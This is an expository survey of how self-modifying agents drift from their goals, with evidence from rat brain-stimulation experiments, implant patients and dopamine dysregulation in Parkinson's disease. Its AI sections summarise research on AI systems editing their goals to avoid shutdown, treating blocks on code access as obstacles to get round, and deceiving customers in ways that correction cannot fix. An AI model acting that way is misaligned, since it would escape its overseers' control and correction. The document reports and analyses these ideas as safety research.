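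| Imperfection | What the error is | Most the agent can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Each score is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10, for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
| Wrong beliefs | Each probability is off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10, for the same values |
| Impatience | It discounts by γ when the right factor is γ* | Depends only on γ and γ* | 87 out of 100, for γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99 |
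| Imperfect choices | Its plan at the start is worth up to ε less than the best plan | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ), at step *t* | From 0.1 to all 10 by step 45, for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 |

Imperfect choices get worse with time, unlike small errors in an agent's utility function or beliefs. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimizes perfectly, so it rejects any edit that looks bad by that function and keeps pursuing the same slightly wrong goal. The function is off by up to ε per step, or ε/(1 − γ) in total. The agent might overrate its own plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Similar reasoning applies to an agent with slightly wrong beliefs.

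A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large, as the impatient agent shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, seven good days followed by nothing are worth 5.2, and seven empty days followed by good days forever are worth 4.8, so the agent picks the single good week. With the correct factor of 0.99, the week is worth 6.8 and the alternative 93.2, so the agent has lost about 86 of a possible 100 in one decision, without any drift. This may be the best description of the starving man, if he knew what he was doing.

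The derivation for imperfect choices is short. Suppose that by step *t* the agent's edits have left it on course to lose an amount δ of future value, on average. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's plan at the start was within ε of the best, so the loss as seen from the start can't be more than ε:

γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹

Since γ is less than 1, dividing by γᵗ⁻¹ makes the limit grow exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent can lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an initial error of 1% of the maximum, the possible loss is 0.29 at step 11, 1.02 at step 23, 3.24 at step 34 and the full 10 by step 45. An initial error ten times smaller delays this by only 22 steps. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same 1% error, can't lose everything before step 460.

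Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that loses nearly this much without breaking any rule of the model. It has only two possible actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each version of it hands over to a next version chosen in advance. With the numbers above, the first 44 versions take the action worth 1, and every version from the 45th on takes the action worth 0. The agent tolerates this at the start because the loss is so far off that it amounts to less than 0.1 after discounting, but at step 44 the loss is one step away.

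This is the nearest formal counterpart to gradual drift, but an observer watching the agent's behavior would see no gradual decline. The agent performs flawlessly for 44 steps and then fails completely. The smooth exponential curve reflects only the growing weight of that failure as it gets closer. The doctor, by contrast, got a little worse with each edit. Her goals also changed, whereas in this model the utility function stays the same and the later versions serve it badly.

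The comparison with agents that can't edit themselves is also somewhat suspect, because most of the difference between the two kinds of agent comes from assuming different standards of accuracy for them. Tětek and colleagues find that agents that can't edit themselves stay within ε of the best. But a fixed policy could also contain an instruction to work well for 44 steps and then stop. The comparison rules this out by assuming that the unedited agent chooses within ε of the best in every situation it meets, while the self-editing agent has to meet that standard only at the start. The different standards may well be reasonable, since an agent that keeps its own decision procedure keeps its accuracy, and one that replaces the procedure might not.

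Tětek and colleagues note that the limit also holds only on average. With the same numbers, an agent could accept an edit with a 1% chance of destroying nearly everything, because a 1% chance of losing 9 is an expected loss of 0.09, which is within its tolerance.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for real minds. Nobody in the model can correct the agent, whereas the doctor had colleagues who might have said something. The agent discounts at a constant rate, which keeps its preferences consistent over time, but people who plan to be in bed by midnight often change their minds as midnight approaches. The model also limits the size of the initial error, while a person's planning errors have no such limit. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more natural models of error would show similar growth, but they haven't proved it. They also wonder whether an agent that knew about its own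 imprecision would be more reluctant to edit itself. It might be, but it would have to work that out with the same imprecise reasoning.

### When a new goal serves the old one

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. The most serious is that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let its enemies see this desire, so that they believe its threats. The other two are curiosities. A utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment in which its stored utility function equals zero, or it could take up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it never expects to use.

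Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) built a general account on this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI system would rationally change its utility function: the system expects the change to serve its old function better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its utility function.

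Their example is an AI system that gains 10 paperclips if someone called Alice cooperates, and promises her a reward that would use up 3 of them. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward would only lose the system 3 paperclips, so it won't do it. Alice expects this and doesn't cooperate, and the system gets nothing. Now suppose the system visibly edits its goals so that breaking a promise counts as being as bad as losing 5 paperclips. It will then give up 3 to keep its promise. Alice can see this, so she cooperates, and the system ends up with 7 paperclips. Changing its goals has left it better off by the standard of its original goals.

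A system would have less need for such an edit if it could rely on its reputation for honesty. But Miller and colleagues observe that the ability to self-modify weakens the effect of reputation. A system that cheated Alice in public could later rewrite itself to be trustworthy. Since a bad reputation would therefore do less to deter it from cheating, people have less reason to trust it even when its reputation is good.

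They also tell a story in which such edits lead to an attractor. A system that wants only paperclips expects its programmers to switch it off, so it edits itself to care equally about paperclips and what the programmers want. Later it divides its concern equally among paperclips, the programmers and humanity in general. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It then uses a lot of computation to search for a hidden switch that its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal. The original system would have objected to this outcome, even though it had good reasons for each change and being switched off would have meant even fewer paperclips.

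How much a system changes its own goals depends on the competition. A system much more powerful than all others has no reason to change its goals to please them. One with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. Among many equals who barely survive, Miller and colleagues expect each system to keep giving up a little of its original goal for a small advantage, until nearly all of them have almost the same utility function, one suited to surviving among the others. The basin of attraction would then contain almost every starting goal. They support this conjecture with a story and present no model that calculates how much each system would give up.

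The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues never rewrite their own goals, because their beliefs are modification-independent, meaning they assume the world won't react to an edit. This result doesn't apply when people react to the edit. Miller and colleagues argue that wireheading isn't a change of goal. If a system tampers with the meter that measures its success, they conclude that it wanted a high reading all along and that its observers were wrong about its goal.

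Humans don't meet the condition that others can see an agent's goal. Nobody can look inside another person's mind to check that a promise has become binding, or quickly create a dread of breaking one. An AI system's code is easier to inspect, but that may not reveal the system's goals, and a rival would have a strong reason to fake them.

### Edits that outrun the evidence

An edit can also damage an agent's ability to learn without changing its goals. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied this with the mathematics of machine learning in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. The tension in the earlier title is that an edit may raise an agent's utility on its current evidence while destroying the conditions it needs to learn anything further.

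Their simplest example is a system that sorts points on a line into pluses and minuses by drawing a polynomial curve and checking whether it lies above or below zero. A curve of degree 1 crosses zero at most once, so the system can label any two points in every possible way, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. With curves of degree *d*, it can label any *d* + 1 points in every possible way. The largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. If the system has 20 examples and may raise the degree whenever its utility goes up, it can keep going to degree 19, because raising the degree never makes the fit worse. At degree 19 it can match all 20 labels even if they are random, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that it will label a twenty-first point correctly.

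Wang and colleagues prove that a self-editing agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the VC dimension of everything its editing policy could reach has a fixed upper bound. Under this guarantee, an agent with enough examples will probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever process produces the examples. A standard theorem gives the number of examples needed, which grows with the bound, but if the VC dimension is unbounded, no number of examples is enough for every case.

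The theorem covers every version the agent could become, as well as its current one. An agent that tries a thousand versions of itself, each containing a single rule, and keeps the one that fits best has chosen from a thousand rules, even though each version looks harmless on its own. The agent could edit any of five parts of itself: its learning method, the rules it can represent, its architecture, the hardware it runs on, or the procedure by which it approves edits. Changing only the learning method does no harm of this kind, but it can't fix unlimited capacity either.

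Wang and colleagues prove that an agent would keep raising its capacity without limit if its utility function directly rewards extra capacity and a capacity-raising edit is always available. Without that reward, they show only that the agent's own motives need not stop it. They suggest a rule that allows an edit only if it reduces error on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the new version under a capacity limit fixed in advance. The rule also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best possible error is 10% and each edit has to gain at least 2 points, it can make at most 10. But the agent might gain by weakening the rule itself, as Eurisko weakened its rules of judgment, so someone has to guard the rule. Wang and colleagues say they haven't solved this problem.

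*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human control. People correct an AI system by giving it a limited number of examples of what it should and shouldn't do, so they can't teach a system that has lost the ability to generalize from examples. If they corrected it for deceiving one customer, it might stop deceiving that customer but keep deceiving the others. The system would be stuck with its current goals without ever having decided to defend them. This may be the most plausible way for a merely careless agent to end up in an attractor.

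But the theorem doesn't prove that this would happen. Going past the limit removes a worst-case guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such guarantees would predict. Any physical mind also has finite memory, so its capacity can't become infinite, and the practical danger is that capacity outgrows the available evidence. In the model, examples come independently from an unchanging source, and the agent edits itself only after proving that its utility will rise immediately. Neither assumption holds for real minds. For example, a man who has wired up his reward center soon has very different experiences, mostly involving the button that stimulates it, and he first pressed that button without proving that it would raise his utility.

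### Declining to improve

Omohundro thinks self-improvement is almost inevitable. If designers block a system's access to its own code, he expects it to treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build another system to do the work. Salib also assumes that AI systems will want to protect their goals, but concludes that most would therefore decline to improve themselves, at least for a while.

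Salib's reason is that an improved system threatens the original in the way that advanced AI is supposed to threaten people. For example, a system that makes paperclips might build a more capable one to collect steel, and the new system might then take apart the old one's hardware and resist being switched off. Copying the original goal might not help. If the goal gives each system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the copy is a stronger competitor for the same steel. The original could give both systems a shared goal, or rewrite its own code instead of building a successor, but Salib argues that it would still have mostly the same trouble controlling the result as human designers do.

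Whether a system declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognize the danger, and to make an improved version keep its goals. A system that can improve itself before it recognizes the danger may do so unaware of the risk. One that recognizes the danger but can't yet control the result will wait. Salib thinks waiting is much more likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see the problem but has so far not been enough to solve it. He therefore predicts that progress would pause near the human level if the decision were left to the AI systems. He answers the objection that competition would force them to continue by saying that AI systems may be able to cooperate more easily than people can.

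People are a counterexample to the assumption that a mind able to recognize this danger will try to avoid it. They go to university, join the army and have children, all of which tend to change what they want, and few refuse for that reason. Perhaps they expect to approve of the change afterwards, as a hedonistic agent would.

Even a system that clearly recognizes the risk of losing its goal might accept it if the same edit could help it pursue that goal better. Suppose that each edit lets a system make 2% more paperclips but carries a 1% chance of corrupting its goal, after which it would make none. Each edit multiplies expected output by 1.02 × 0.99, a gain of just under 1%, so a system that cares only about the expected number of paperclips will keep accepting edits. After 100 edits, its expected output is about 2.7 times what it was, but there is a 63% chance that it no longer has the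 goal of making paperclips, even though it judged every edit correctly by its original goal. A system whose utility has a ceiling would be more cautious. The chess player that already wins 80% of its games can raise its win rate by at most 20 percentage points, so it should refuse any edit with more than a 20% chance of leaving it unable to win.

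## Animal experiments on self-stimulation and starvation

The formal models did not explain why a man with food in his kitchen would press a button until he starved. That story comes from experiments in which rats could send current into their own brains. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect at McGill University in the early 1950s, but their rats ate normally. Other researchers' rats starved about a decade later, and their feeding schedule was a large part of the reason. A French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon gives the familiar version of the story, linking Olds and Milner's work to a rat that discovers the lever and then stimulates itself without a break, no longer even taking time to eat.

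### The first lever

The discovery began when an electrode missed its target in one rat's brain. Olds wanted to stimulate an area that controls sleep, and he gave each rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it entered one corner of a box. The rat with the misplaced electrode kept coming back to the corner. Olds (1956) recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a magazine article partly reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that he first took this for curiosity. By the second day he could steer the rat to almost any spot by giving it a shock for each step in that direction.

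In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) tested 15 male rats. According to SimpleStudy's student revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, each rat had an electrode in one of nine brain areas, and pressing a lever sent 0.5 to 5 volts through it. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The half hour was the control, since a merely restless rat would press just as much without the current. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

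| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area, in the middle of the forebrain | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract, a bundle of fibers leading to the thalamus | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

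The four rats with septal electrodes were clearly pressing for the current, while the two with electrodes in the hearing pathway didn't press the lever when it delivered current. A single press was enough to count a whole interval, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that a rat spent 92% of its time pressing. Olds and Milner also tested only one or two rats for most electrode sites.

This experiment couldn't have shown starvation, because the rats spent about three and a half hours a day in the box and, according to SimpleStudy, had food and water the rest of the time.

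The rats also gave up the lever easily. When Olds switched off the current for the first rat he trained to press, it tried the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. When he switched the current back on and gave the rat one free shock, it started pressing again. The rat's urge to press faded soon after the current stopped, whereas the doctor who edited her motives would keep her new goals even after somebody took away the control panel.

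### What a rat will give up

Olds also tested a rat that he hadn't fed for 24 hours. He put mash at both ends of a T-shaped track and stimulated the rat's brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never going on to the food. It passed up a meal for the stimulation, though a rat can easily survive a day without food.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how much pain rats would endure to stimulate their own brains. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more pulses at another. Olds raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food endured for a meal. In some cases, he judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as that hunger.

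How often a rat pressed the lever depended heavily on the electrode's position. When the lever did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, rats often pressed it 5,000 times an hour, compared with about 200 when the electrode was at the front of the forebrain.

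The electrode's position also affected whether a rat ever had enough stimulation. Olds let some rats press for 24 or 48 hours at a stretch, and those with electrodes in the hypothalamus went on for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had the lever for 24 hours. Olds and Milner's keenest rats in 1954 also had septal electrodes, so they might well have lost interest in the lever if their sessions had been longer.

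### Food or stimulation

In two 1965 experiments, one by Spies and one by Routtenberg and Lindy (*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*), rats could stimulate their brains during the one session a day in which they could eat. The rats preferred the stimulation to eating and "in effect, self-starved", according to Panksepp's (1967) summary in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*. Panksepp gives no death count, so the phrase probably describes how little the rats ate.

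The result again depended on where the electrode was placed. Routtenberg and Lindy used both septal and hypothalamic sites. Olds's long sessions suggest that the hypothalamus would be the more dangerous site, because rats with electrodes there didn't tire of the current.

The schedule made it much easier for a rat to starve. If, for example, food and the lever are available together for only an hour a day, a rat that presses for the whole hour gets nothing to eat until the next day's session. It can starve by preferring the current for just that hour each day. If food were always available, it would have to prefer the current for nearly the whole day, every day, to starve. Even Olds's rat that pressed for 26 hours stopped to sleep, and a rat that ate a good meal at each such break might survive.

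Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat press a lever for brain stimulation day and night for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in total. The rat had shown no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test.

The rat could make 42,000 presses a day and still have time for other things. At 5,000 an hour, a rate Olds often recorded, that many presses would take less than eight and a half hours. At 2,000 an hour they would take 21, leaving three hours a day for everything else. No rat lives 20 days without water, and this one could hardly have kept up such a pace without food, so it presumably ate and drank. Its survival doesn't show that it ate normally or kept its weight, and another rat might have done worse.

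### Hungry, full and still pressing

Rats may ignore food because the current satisfies their hunger. The summary printed with Olds's 1956 article describes rats satisfying their hunger, thirst and sex drives with electricity. The man with the button also doesn't mind his hunger while the current is on.

Olds's later measurements make this doubtful. At some sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and at one level of current a rat pressed about three times as much when hungry. When Olds delivered the current on a fixed schedule, instead of letting the rats press for it, some ate more than usual. The hypothalamic sites where the current increased eating were usually also those where rats pressed fastest. At one forebrain site, the current raised a rat's food intake by almost half, and the same rat pressed more than 1,000 times an hour to get the current. Olds allowed that a single electrode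 might be reaching two neighboring systems, one for reward and one for hunger. Either way, a rat that ignores its food to press the lever may be hungrier because of the current.

Panksepp tested the reverse, whether a full stomach would stop the pressing. He fitted four rats with stomach tubes and aimed their electrodes at points in the lateral hypothalamus less than a millimeter apart. Every fifth press also pumped a little water, milk or sugar solution into the stomach. Two of the rats began to pause, one after 9 ml of milk and the other after 22 ml. A pulse of current given without a press started them pressing again, but they paused at shorter and shorter intervals.

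The other two rats kept pressing. One drank 59 ml of sugar solution, which raised its weight by 21%, and was still pressing when Panksepp ended the session in the hope of saving it. He found it dead the next morning and thought the concentrated sugar might have drawn water out of its tissues. If so, it died with a full stomach because it wouldn't stop pressing. Bodily signals had little influence on pressing in either direction for a rat like this one, which makes it more plausible that hunger would fail to stop the man.

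### Wanting and liking

These experiments measured what rats did, and many researchers assumed from this that they knew how the rats felt. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recalls that psychologists in 1954 equated reinforcement with reward, and reward with pleasure. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, used "reward" more narrowly, to mean whatever an animal will work to get. They found that in monkeys, rewarding stimulation at some sites activates cells that also respond to the sight or taste of food. The stimulation may therefore reproduce some of food's effects on the brain, but this doesn't show whether it feels like eating.

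Olds had worried that the pressing might be a compulsion caused by the small box, so he made rats run a maze for the current. Their first run each day, before they had received any stimulation, took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. The rats remembered where the current was and went to get it, which is good evidence that they wanted it but much weaker evidence that they enjoyed it.

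The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have argued that the brain produces wanting, the pull toward something, and liking, the pleasure of having it, by partly separate means. They judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, won't feed themselves, but they still lick their lips normally when sugar reaches their tongues.

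Berridge and Valenstein (1991), in *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?*, found that the stimulation made rats want food without making them like it more. They stimulated sites where the current made the rats eat, and watched the rats' faces while sugar solution ran into their mouths. The rats looked no more pleased than they did without the current, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

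If the lever works in the same way, a rat might press it thousands of times an hour without much enjoyment, and it would be wrong to describe the starving man as dying of bliss. The hedonistic agent in the formal models edits itself and is then always satisfied, whereas a man driven by wanting alone would press the lever, get little from it, and want to press it again. He might agree with everyone else that his condition was dreadful and be grateful to anyone who cut the wire. But Berridge and Valenstein were observing reactions to a taste, and rats have no known facial expression that shows enjoyment of a pulse of current. The pressing rats may therefore have enjoyed it, but unlike people with electrodes, they can't describe what they feel.

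Rats did not always seek as much current as possible. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation. Each press on one lever also raised the current slightly, and each press on the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. One of Yampolskiy's machines, designed to store an ever larger number as its reward, would have kept pressing the lever that raised the current. The rats may have found a strong current unpleasant, because it spreads further from the electrode and can reach cells whose stimulation is punishing, as Olds found in part of the hypothalamus.

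### Drugs and a second lever

Researchers have also let animals dose themselves with drugs. In *Toxicity Associated With Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) let rats inject themselves with heroin or cocaine at any hour for 30 days. Of the rats on cocaine, 90% died, and rats in this group lost up to 47% of their body weight. Of the rats on heroin, 36% died even though the group kept its weight, so starvation can't account for those deaths. Cocaine is toxic in large doses and may have killed many of the rats in its group before they could starve. Electrical self-stimulation carries no comparable risk of overdose, so these death rates are a poor guide to its effects.

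The cocaine rats had little else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) made rats choose between an injection of cocaine and a drink of water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% of them preferred the drink. Saccharin has no calories, so they weren't choosing it for nourishment. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including session length, and a rat that prefers a sweet drink in a short session might still overdose if it had cocaine all night. But the fact that an animal keeps pressing the only lever in a bare cage is weak evidence that it would ignore everything else in a richer one.

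### A person who chooses the implant

The rats didn't choose to have electrodes implanted, and most of them presumably learned what the lever did by stepping on it. A person considering an implant could read about the rats first and refuse the surgery, as a realistic agent who cared about meals and friends would. These experiments all start after the surgery, so they provide no evidence about how many people would refuse.

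The experiments are more informative about what might happen to someone who accepted. Olds's hungry rat had experienced both the food and the current, and still stopped before reaching the food. A person would know more than the rat about the consequences of not eating, but that knowledge would help only if it could counter the urge to press the button in the moment. The experiments don't test whether it could, because the rats couldn't be warned.

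Unlike a rat, a person could also take precautions in advance. They could ask for an electrode where the desire for stimulation wears off, as it did for Olds's septal rat, or give someone else control of the power supply. They could also keep company and other pleasures within reach. Even without these precautions, the man in the story always has food available, which Routtenberg and Lindy's rats did not. In that respect he is closer to Valenstein and Beer's rat, which was alive and still pressing for stimulation after 20 days.

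## Evidence from people: patients' case reports and surveys of value change

Unlike rats, people with electrodes in their brains can say whether they enjoy the current or would like to stop. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes one such patient, a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. Her doctors had put an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, which relays signals from the body. (One essay about the case calls her epileptic, but the implant was for the pain.) According to *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, she also received a stimulator that she could operate herself when the pain got too bad.

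Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current aroused her sexually. The feeling grew stronger when she left the device running at 75% of its maximum amplitude, and she often added short bursts at full strength, though these didn't bring her to orgasm. The case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, describes how she kept using the device despite several episodes of racing heartbeat. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current.

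In the two years before the report, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, went through periods of compulsive water drinking and was otherwise almost entirely inactive. Her life doesn't sound very blissful, and her behavior fits the idea that a person can want something intensely without liking it much, although the passage doesn't describe how much pleasure she still felt by then.

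The current also had many effects besides pleasure. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and partly numb. Her verbal abilities got worse, her spatial abilities got better, and her level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. It is hard to say which of these changes kept her using the dial, and pain relief may also have contributed.

Unlike the man with the button, she sometimes wanted to stop. More than once, she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. She seems to have kept her original standard, which the doctor with the control panel lost for good, but to have stopped acting on it whenever the craving returned. Alexander's computer player is similar, since he regrets staying up but does it again the next night. Handing over the device was a form of precommitment, but her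 relatives evidently gave it back. Nautilus adds that they eventually pressed her to seek help.

### Patient B-19

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began reporting on patients with implanted electrodes in the early 1960s. His most notorious patient, known only as B-19, was the subject of a 1972 paper by Moan and Heath. According to Mind Hacks, B-19 was a 24-year-old gay man who had been hospitalized repeatedly with suicidal depression and turned out to have temporal lobe epilepsy. He consented to the implant, which had a non-sexual purpose. Heath then used it to test whether pleasurable stimulation would encourage B-19 to have sex with a female prostitute, and B-19 did so.

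Mind Hacks calls this one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy. Homosexuality isn't an illness, so the experiment offered B-19 no cure for anything he had. His consent is also doubtful, because a suicidal man who depends on his psychiatrist for treatment is in a poor position to refuse him. (Mind Hacks mentions a claim that the CIA funded Heath, but found no reliable reference for it.)

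The experiment bears on goal drift as well as wireheading, since Heath was trying to use reward to change what a man wanted in the rest of his life. It is poor evidence that he succeeded, because a single encounter, arranged by Heath and accompanied by stimulation, shows only that B-19 could do what Heath hoped for. To show that B-19's desires had changed, someone would have had to follow him for years without stimulation and without Heath watching.

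### A little happier

Deep brain stimulation, in which a device under the skin of the chest sends current to electrodes in the brain, has since become an ordinary treatment for Parkinson's disease. Doctors usually choose the settings, and some patients have asked them for more stimulation than the treatment required. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, discusses one such patient, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. When his battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10, and Nautilus reported his answers.

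| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level of both. The next day he felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that a person should leave room for moods to swing both ways. The man gave in. He soon stopped coming to his checkups, and his doctors lost track of him.

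This resembles Sotala's story of small edits that lead to bliss. But the man had felt perfect happiness at 4 volts the day before, so he may have wanted that feeling back regardless of his mood at 3 volts. He also found 5 volts unpleasant. If he had controlled the dial himself, he might have settled at 4, like Stein and Ray's rats, which kept their current within a fairly narrow range.

Other patients have also valued their stimulators for reasons their doctors didn't intend. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who had discovered by 2005 that switching his device on and off gave him a feeling like morphine, and who grew fond of doing it. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulator even though her symptoms hadn't improved, so she no longer judged the treatment by the standard she had when she agreed to surgery.

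Specialists disagree about how often patients would seek more stimulation if they controlled it. The neurologist Helen Mayberg told Frank that stimulating the reward system will produce people who demand more and more. Her own method targets a different area, which is overactive in depression. One of her patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited for euphoria, but it never came. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer does stimulate a reward pathway to treat depression. He says he has never seen hypomania, a mild form of mania, in these patients, and that too much current makes them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both are judging from their own patients, and doctors adjust the current for Schlaepfer's, so his experience doesn't settle what patients would do if they controlled it themselves.

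Surgeons also use reward-center stimulation to treat addiction. The *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describe an obese woman with a severe cleaning compulsion who received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, where the German patient had his. Her compulsions eased, and she also stopped smoking and lost a good deal of weight, though it wasn't clear that the stimulation caused these other changes. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, a recent review, reports that addicted patients' clinical scores improved by 56% in the best result. Stimulating the reward system can evidently relieve a compulsion as well as create one, and a large part of the difference may be that the patient isn't rewarded for pressing anything.

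### Whether anyone has starved

There appears to be no documented case of a person starving because of brain stimulation. The woman with the thalamic electrode came closest to the man in the story, since she gave up nearly everything besides the stimulation, but the published account of her decline doesn't report that she stopped eating. She also lived with people who noticed her condition, while the man apparently did not.

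Alexey Turchin and a co-author argue that wireheading could contribute to the decline of civilization, so they would have had good reason to cite a death from it. They say that only a few accidental cases in people are known, and that none was full wireheading because the current reached only part of the reward system. Their examples of people who died while neglecting their bodies are computer gamers who played for days. The idea that a person would starve while stimulating their own brain is therefore still an extrapolation from rats on an unusual feeding schedule.

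### Patients who raise their own dose

The closest natural case to people repeatedly editing their own motives is dopamine dysregulation syndrome, which affects some people with Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's destroys cells that produce dopamine, so patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or drugs that imitate dopamine. Patients with the syndrome take more and more of these drugs, well beyond what they need to control their movements. Because dopamine is also involved in wanting, each extra dose affects the motives with which the patient decides about the next one.

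According to *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, patients say they increase their doses to avoid feeling anxious, low or afraid when a dose wears off. They keep increasing the dose even when the drugs make them writhe and jerk involuntarily. Parkinson's disease gets worse with time and often requires higher doses, so an increase can look reasonable to both patient and doctor, as each of the thirty changes did to the doctor's colleagues.

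*The Identification and Challenges of Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome* (Sulaiman and Leppla, 2025) describes an extreme case, a 48-year-old man who came to the emergency room and said he was taking up to 20 pills of 250 mg levodopa a day, about 5 grams in all. The hospital gave him one pill every eight hours, less than a sixth of that. He insisted that this wasn't enough, and said the same when the doctors increased it to one every six hours. He had a history of opioid addiction and only a presumed diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, so he isn't a typical patient.

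The drugs can also give people new desires. Some patients start to gamble, shop or binge on food compulsively, or become preoccupied with sex, and others spend hours repeating a pointless task. They took the drugs to move better, and nobody chose these desires. Yudkowsky warned of the same kind of accident in people who upgrade their own brains.

#### How many patients, and for how long

Most estimates put the syndrome at between 2% and 4% of Parkinson's patients. *Impact of Impulse Control Disorders on Sleep-Wake Regulation in Parkinson's Disease* gives a range starting at 0.6%, and *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a recent review, gives one reaching 10.4%. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease* reports 15 cases among 364 patients at a British clinic and 7 among 202 at an Italian one. Both were specialist centers, which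 attract difficult cases, so their counts may overstate the rate. But patients are embarrassed to discuss their behavior, which would make the counts too low.

Even by the highest estimate, about nine in ten patients who take a drug that acts on their motives don't develop the syndrome. These figures suggest a smaller basin of attraction than the one in the toy calculation, which included every starting point. A person's starting point affects their chance of being in the basin, since the syndrome is more likely in men, people who develop Parkinson's disease early, and people who already shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. But prescriptions limit how much of the drug most patients can get, and more of them might develop the syndrome if the supply were unrestricted.

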